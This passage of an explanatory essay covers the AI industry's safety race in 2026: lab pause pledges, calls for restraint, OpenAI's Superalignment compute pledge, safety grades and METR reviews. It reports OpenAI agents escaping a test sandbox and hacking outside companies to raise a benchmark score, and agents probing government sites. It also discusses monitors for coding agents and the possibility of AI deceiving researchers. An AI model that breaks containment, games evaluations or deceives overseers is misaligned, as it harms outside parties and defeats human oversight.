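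Full enmity seems unrealistic, since few people think a rival company's safe and useful AI would be as bad as a catastrophe. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but not for five, so the model can produce a dangerous race without much hatred if there are many teams.

The assumption that precautions only slow a team down is more doubtful. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work pays for itself. Accidents can happen before the end of a race and frighten the people in it, as one did at OpenAI in 2026, but the only accident in the model is the final disaster. The model also leaves out negotiation between teams and government regulation. Armstrong and colleagues list several of its simplifications, including the equal enmity between all teams, and recommend building trust, merging projects and making agreements to escape the race. Nobody can measure *µ* or *e*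 for real companies, and the model gives any risk from zero to nearly 100% depending on their values.

The model is useless as a forecast, but it shows that the outcome can be reckless even when no team is, since every team in it would prefer that all teams take full precautions. It can't explain why so little happened before about 2010, because nobody was close enough to powerful AI then to be racing for it.

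### Anthropic's reason for joining

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates his argument for doing so. He expects that quite a few organizations will be able to build powerful AI, so the risk depends heavily on how they build it. He argues that a company at the frontier can develop safety methods that others copy and attract good researchers by behaving responsibly, which pushes its rivals to behave better too. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and claims that it can make the total risk lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

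He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is roughly what Coxon said people at the company believed. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

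The objection is that a company that races carefully is still racing. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practices are far from good enough. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can improve others' practices from second place.

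*Racing to the Precipice* can't settle this, because its model treats all teams as identical. Adding a third identical team raises the risk, but Anthropic's case depends on its being different from the other labs. A simpler calculation shows how the result depends on the other labs' response. Suppose two labs would each carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if they got there first. A third lab with a 10% risk then joins them and has a one-in-three chance of winning. If the others carry on as before, the total risk falls from 20% to about 17%. If they copy the newcomer and each reduce their own risk to 15%, it falls to about 13%. But if competition makes them hurry and their risk rises above 25%, the total risk is higher than if the third lab had stayed out.

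There is evidence of both effects. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published something similar that December, followed by Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Other labs might have written rules anyway, but the order of events is what Amodei's argument predicts.

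On the other hand, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race by September 2026. Its lead has surely made its rivals hurry, but nobody knows by how much, and whether Anthropic's net effect was positive or negative depends on that.

### How the pause pledges weakened

In theory, the frameworks offered a way out of the race, because a lab that commits in advance to stop at a certain point doesn't have to decide under pressure. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

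On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. In the new text, quoted by PC Gamer, the company argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

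Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under those conditions, a company in second place could continue development even if it thought the risk was just as significant.

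We would expect this reaction from competition, but not from diffusion of responsibility. Anthropic saw that nobody else would stop, and gave that as its reason for not promising to stop either. The reasoning is sound if a pause at one lab wouldn't slow the others. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise in September 2023. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change by saying the company should not be "tying" itself to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him there because he knows he will want to steer toward the Sirens when he hears them. Likewise, a promise to resist competitive pressure is of little use if the company can drop it when the pressure rises.

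The other labs had already made their rules depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI said in its December 2023 framework that it would not keep developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival.

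Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it might pause development if its safeguards weren't sufficient. In 2025 it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for "the industry collectively", and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. It reasoned that one company's precautions do society little good if a comparable model is available without them.

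Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its critical threshold. A model reached the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so one no more dangerous than a model already on the market might not count.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, published a review of the companies' safety practices. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were all "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute isn't neutral, because it has campaigned against the companies' plans, but anyone can compare the old and new wording of the frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun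 to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

Clauses like OpenAI's are easy to defend individually, but together they mean that one company's careless release could lead several others to loosen their rules.

### The calls for restraint in 2026

Two weeks after that review appeared, an accident prompted more caution than the frameworks had. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

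A week later, employees of the frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that it had 1,134 signatories on its first day, among them Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

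Nobody had to slow down because of this letter. Still, it was better than the conclusion Michie's colleagues signed at Lake Como in 1972, because the employees asked for specific preparations while there was time to make them.

In August OpenAI said it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Its rivals didn't join in. Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Someone who believes that will see a joint slowdown by the leading labs as part of that danger.

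Amodei made his own call on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
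- Labs in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. John McCarthy made the same argument in 1972, but unlike McCarthy, Amodei said when it stopped applying. He wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

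*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Altman agreed within hours and promised the same access for evaluators. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had already talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

Later that month, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had just paused training again after more incidents involving its agents. On September 29, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

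The labs tried again on November 30. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of safeguards required before each increase. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

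### Whom the proposals would help

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out small ones. He argued that fixed compliance costs would burden small companies more. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but 20% for a startup that earns $100 million. He also said the plan couldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

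The objection is much stronger against a law that covers small models than against one that covers only frontier models. Amodei presented his proposal as frontier legislation, but its scope would depend on where Congress drew the line. Exempting small models also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about systems that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails, as VandeHei and Allen note.

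Karpf's criticism is harder to answer. A company in the lead gains most from a rule that slows everyone, because it stays ahead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observed in his newsletter that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the sale. The sale went ahead in November. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine but argues that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on it. Independent monitors, for example, lack a bank regulator's power to impose serious penalties.

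### Action or another postponement?

The labs took some steps without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training more than once and said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a more advanced model for research on its successors.

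Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how these steps would affect when dangerous AI arrives, using a forecasting model built by Lifland's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. "Full automation" here means that AI can do AI research as well as the best people.

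| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continued in the meantime, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

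Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic much of its lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, since they gave something up, but it does very little to protect everyone else unless Anthropic used the six weeks unusually well.

Labs make all the larger steps conditional on rivals taking them too. OpenAI argues that without shared rules the cautious labs would fall behind. In a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues describe, a sincere lab should say this, because mutual restraint is its best outcome and restraint alone is among its worst. But a lab that doesn't want to slow down can say the same thing and count on a rival to refuse. Even with goodwill, the condition is hard to meet. If five labs each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a limit, there would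 be only a 33% chance that all five accepted.

A lab's efforts to make the condition come true are a better guide to its sincerity. By that measure Amodei's proposals are fairly credible, because he let in outside evaluators before his rivals did and asked for a law under which the government could block his own company's models. OpenAI's proposal is less complete. The company suggests measuring models by how well they predict text, but doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

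Responsibility can also be passed on only so far. The employees asked the government for help, the companies asked Congress for a law, and the president pointed to China. Each has a competitor to worry about, so they are in a larger version of the race between labs rather than bystanders waiting for someone else to act. To stop responsibility being passed on, Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

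He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be made safe. That statement includes no test for when the company should change its mind, though its 2023 policy had tried to provide one.

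## What frontier labs promised and what they spent

A promise of staff or computing power ought to be easier to check than a promise to stop, which nobody can check until the time comes. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind of resource in July 2023, but people still disagree about how much it owed and to whom.

### Ten months of Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, "could arrive this decade" and might lead to human extinction. It admitted that it had no way to control such a system. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to solve the core technical problems within four years, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Few earlier forecasts came with a warning, a claim that useful work was possible, and a commitment to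 do that work with dedicated resources.

Developers usually align a model by having people judge its answers and training it toward the ones they prefer, which stops working once the model's answers are too advanced for people to judge. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. To trust this researcher, the team would need AI systems that help people judge difficult answers, and automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the model. As a final test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them.

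Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so the announcement added fewer safety researchers than it seemed to.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded their Superalignment team of about 25 people and gave the remaining members other jobs in the company.

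For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. They all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share of the company's regular budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

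The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, Altman returned, and Sutskever stopped coming to work. His absence left the team without the one member who had enough influence to get it more computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the boardroom fight can't fully explain it.

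Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people whose team has just been dissolved have reasons to complain. But Leike said under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The refused requests are the most telling detail, since they rule out the possibility that the team got little compute because it needed no more.

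In April 2026 an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker* put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%. The same numbers appear in Kahn's article, but only as one source's example of how OpenAI might have scheduled the team's allocation. The investigation also drew on memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, accused Altman of deception, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Both men later founded rival companies, which is a reason to look for other evidence before relying on their view of Altman.

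### How much was 20%?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. Because chips keep working for years, a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 could mean either a fifth of the hardware for four years or a fixed amount of computing spread over four years.

To use made-up numbers, suppose the hardware OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth. This example shows how much depends on the wording.

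| Reading of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Owed in the fourth year | Owed over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has, every year | 20 | 160 | 300 |
| 20% of the July 2023 hardware, every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 hardware, every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1.5% for three years and the rest in the fourth | 1.5 | 15.5 | 20 |

The words "to date" in OpenAI's announcement rule out the first reading, because they exclude hardware the company had yet to secure. Many people probably understood the promise that way, though. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it included future purchases. US senators later asked the company about 20% of its computing resources, without mentioning a date.

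The other three readings all fit the announcement, and Kahn's source mentioned each as a possibility. They differ by a factor of four over the whole period and by a factor of 13 in the first year. Even the most generous falls to 2.5% of the company's total by the fourth year, or 20 units out of 800.

If the team received 1% to 2% of the July 2023 hardware, it would have got at most a tenth of what OpenAI owed it on the second reading, and between a fifth and two-fifths on the third. On the last reading, OpenAI would have been roughly on schedule when it disbanded the team.

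There is a case for providing the compute late, since the plan called for vast amounts only after the automated researcher existed, and 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of a large lab's chips well in their first few months. But the team was asking for more than it got, and OpenAI closed it before the compute-intensive stage began. Delay is also risky if superintelligence may come within the decade. In Gan's model of how labs divide their computing power, the shift that greatly reduced risk happened mostly early on.

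OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by stating how many chip-hours it would provide, when it would provide each part and which teams would receive them. If it didn't want rivals to know how many chips it had, an outside auditor could have confirmed the spending without publishing the total.

### Who was the computing power for?

In 2024 OpenAI told the senators that the pledge had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". It said it was still upholding the commitment, but didn't say how much it had spent.

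The original announcement partly supports this defense. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. So Superalignment had no clear right to the whole 20%, even though a sentence in the announcement's opening mentions both the team and the computing power.

But the letter to the senators also changed the purpose of the 20% pledge, from "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" in 2023 to "AI safety", which can include keeping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. The 2023 announcement had treated such work as separate from the new team's research, which would add to existing efforts against misuse, disinformation and bias.

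Suppose those existing efforts already used the equivalent of 12% of the July 2023 hardware. If the pledge covers only superintelligence alignment, OpenAI must provide another 20%. If it covers all safety work, OpenAI must provide only another 8%, none of which has to go to superintelligence research.

The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the letter of its pledge. It did break the promise that most readers, and apparently the team itself, thought it had made. It may well have met the broadest version of the pledge already, because the company has grown so fast that a fifth of its 2023 hardware is now a small part of what it runs.

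### The missing headcounts

Staff numbers should be easier to report than computing power, but most labs don't publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a questionnaire that the institute sent to nine AI companies in April 2026. The institute asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team that works mainly on technical safety research. It asked companies to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

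Five companies returned the questionnaire, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions, so the survey produced no headcount for research on controlling more advanced AI.

- OpenAI named two leaders and eight areas of work, including automated alignment and the detection of scheming.
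- Anthropic listed four teams "and more", and described itself as having begun as a safety research lab.
- Meta named its teams and linked to a report.
- Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank.

A lab with an impressive number has a good reason to publish it, so the labs' silence is mild evidence that their numbers are unimpressive. The evidence is only mild because safety work and product work overlap, which makes an honest number hard to give, and because a lab may not want to help rivals work out whom to recruit. But the labs could give a range, or report both a narrow count and a broad one.

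Other parts of the Index suggest which precautions the companies are willing to take. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, a test that is slow and expensive. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after the company had started using the model widely among its own staff. Waiting for them would have cost little money but would have delayed that use.

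### What the labs publish

Since the labs don't disclose their staff or computing power, one researcher tried to estimate their priorities from their publications. The analysis, posted online in 2026, covered 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 on. The researcher used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety.

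Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which had the strongest reputation for safety. This surprised the researcher, who suggested that Anthropic's reputation dated mostly from 2023, but also said that its product teams might have started publishing more.

Readers soon found problems with the data. The count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts, and one reader listed 15 of them. If half of the 86 posts counted were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50% to 57%. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its language model work than it is.

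A more basic criticism is that labs share safety research much more freely than research that would help a competitor. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, ten on safety and 90 on capabilities. It publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capabilities projects, so safety makes up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only four capabilities projects, safety's share of publications rises to 67%, even though the lab is doing no more safety work than before.

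The researcher answered that the labs' successful work should still be published after about six months. A critic replied that frontier labs rarely share anything that improves their best models. If the critic is right, counting publications more carefully wouldn't help, because the unpublished projects are the ones that matter for the comparison. The conference survey described earlier has the same weakness for papers that come from companies.

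### Grades for existential safety

The Index also gives the companies letter grades. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, gathered up to June 3, 2026, and graded each company in the areas they knew best. The grades are meant to reflect fixed standards rather than compare the companies with each other, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

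One area is existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its controls on the AI it uses internally, its own safety research and its support for safety research elsewhere.

| Company | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
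| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The highest grade for existential safety in the Index's tables is D+. The Index states in its text that no company exceeds C-, but the tables are the better guide. Existential safety is one of six equally weighted areas, so a company can get a D+ for it and still finish with a C+ overall.

According to the Future of Life Institute, several of these companies expect AGI within two to five years. None of the nine had published a safety plan that gave a numerical probability of losing control. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute concluded that reassuring statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

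The institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, chose the panel. Two of the seven experts, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, had argued publicly for years that AI could be catastrophic. A panel that agreed with Andrew Ng about the danger would have graded far more generously, or might not have graded this area at all. The grades also depend on what companies choose to disclose, so the experts can't always distinguish a lab with no plan from a lab with an unpublished one. Z.ai, for example, said it had a strategy but hadn't made it public.

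The grades are therefore weak evidence of how much a company spends on safety. The documents behind them are better evidence, because anyone can check whether a lab has published a plan, answered a question or changed its pause pledge. The gap between the top three companies and the rest also looks reliable. The experts found no sign of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's xAI.

### The case for spreading safety through the company

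The labs answer most of this by saying that a separate safety team with its own budget is the wrong thing to look for. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn reported that they wanted to put more effort into testing the models the company was building and less into theories about how to control future ones. On this view, the people who train a model are best placed to make it safe.

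This makes some sense, because a safety researcher who works with the product engineers can change the model that people get, while a separate team can produce good research that nobody uses. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team but didn't entirely drop its plan. The company's list of safety work in 2026 includes automating alignment, which had been the team's central idea.

Some of the newer work had no counterpart in 2023. OpenAI now uses one of its most capable models to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitor reads the whole exchange, including the agent's reasoning, and raises an alert if the agent seems to be doing something the user didn't intend. Anthropic has promised to log all critical AI development and have AI search the records for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything".

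Monitoring like this can use a lot of computing power that would never appear in a research team's budget. Constantin reported in 2026 that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% in overhead. That figure matches the 2023 pledge, but it is a percentage of the monitored work, so monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing power depends on how much of the company's work the monitor covers.

So the labs are probably right that they do much more safety work than they did in 2023, but that doesn't mean they do more of the kind OpenAI had promised. A company has commercial reasons to stop its products from embarrassing it and to keep its coding agents from damaging its own systems. It has much less commercial reason to work out how to control a machine that doesn't exist yet, which is why that research needed a protected budget. One of the Index's experts made a related point, that "detection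 is not prevention", about methods that look for problems inside models.

The argument also makes the labs' claims harder to check, because outsiders can't tell how much safety work anyone does if it is everyone's job. A lab that believed the argument could still estimate how many hours and chips went to each purpose, as companies routinely do for research tax credits.

### Is the work good enough?

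A large budget can pay for poor work, and a count of staff or chips would not reveal the failures, so some outsiders have tried to judge the results instead. Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed.

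METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

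This finding is more worrying than any of the letter grades. If the models are safe only because their abilities are limited, that protection disappears as they improve, and the company spends most of its effort improving them.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The published version is critical enough that Anthropic's power to veto it doesn't seem to have softened it much.

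In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access. The review considers the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had kept its rating at "low", but was less confident in it than before because its best tests had become too easy to reveal much about the models.

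Anthropic gave METR better access for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), sharing a great deal of private data, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. Readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

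### When AI does the research

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is 15 months from now and eight months after the four-year Superalignment pledge ends.

In 2023 the company wanted to automate alignment research so that safety work could keep up with progress in AI. Its newer goal is to automate AI research of every kind. A system that can do this could also study alignment, but someone has to decide how much of its time to spend on that.

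At present a lab's safety effort depends partly on whom it hires. If machines do most of the research, the way a lab divides its computing power will largely determine how it divides its research, and headcounts will reveal very little. Promising 20% of computing power to alignment would then mean promising it about a fifth of the lab's research, and the difference between computing power "secured to date" and "secured from now on" would matter even more than it did in 2023.

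Automation could also weaken safety checks. In its policy, Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that very capable systems might deceive people or hide evidence. If they did, spending a safety budget on their research could do more harm than good.

### The December deadline

The White House announced the newest promise on December 3, 2026. It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

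The first half of this promise changes little for at least three of the six companies, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all named safety teams in the Index's survey. It could matter more at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. But a team can be any size, so a company could meet the deadline by giving a few existing employees a new title. As OpenAI's experience shows, even a team with famous leaders and a publicly announced budget can lack the resources it needs.

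The auditors are the more important half, because the Index found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. An auditor with access to internal records could answer most of the questions outsiders now have to guess at, such as how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get and how often managers turn down their requests. The companies will have to choose their auditors before the standards for internal controls exist, so the usefulness of the audits will depend largely on whether the January rules require anyone to check those figures.

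## How funders acted on their own forecasts

Philanthropists are easier to check than frontier labs because many publish their grants, and the largest also published its forecasts. A billionaire who expected dangerous AI within 20 years could pay other people to work on the problem without worrying about rival labs or hiring committees.

### The first donors

The Rockefeller Foundation supported the 1972 conference at Lake Como, but regular donations for AI safety began only in the 2000s. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel became one of the Singularity Institute's largest early donors, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, also supported it. In 2012 Tallinn co-founded a center at Cambridge University to study existential risk, with AI as its main topic, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Thiel and Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind,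 so they were funding more powerful AI as well as attempts to make it safe.

Safety work received little money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) at about $1 million each. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million.

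In 2014, Elon Musk said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat." The next year he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The grant exceeded the combined budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute over the program's three years, but was only about a quarter of the $38 million he put into OpenAI.

### What Open Philanthropy expected in 2016

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that risks from advanced AI would become a major priority.

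In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been one of the organization's causes, but a lower priority.

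His colleague Muehlhauser was even less certain. His 70% interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years, though he was confident it would take more than ten. That prediction has held so far, because his definition required a machine to match the typical worker in 95% of occupations, including physical ones.

Karnofsky once accepted a version of John McCarthy's argument for waiting. He thought powerful AI would use such different methods that early safety research would probably be irrelevant. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, if powerful AI might arrive within 20 years, today's methods might still matter. Second, he had learned of technical problems that people could already work on, such as preventing a system from seizing control of its own reward signal, a danger McCarthy had noted in 1972.

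Karnofsky did all this even though he thought AI's effects would be good on the whole and a catastrophic accident was not very likely. His moderate forecast and fear were enough for him to act because he was willing to bet on small chances of very large effects.

But he was mostly betting senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money. He saw few projects he could fund without much further work. He also worried about relying too much on technical advice from close friends, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. To test his views, he and his colleagues spoke to 25 AI researchers. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, although a few prominent people who were probably skeptical declined to talk.

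### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) justified its largest early AI grant, $30 million to OpenAI over three years, partly by the possibility of short timelines. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the funding itself, because most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI.

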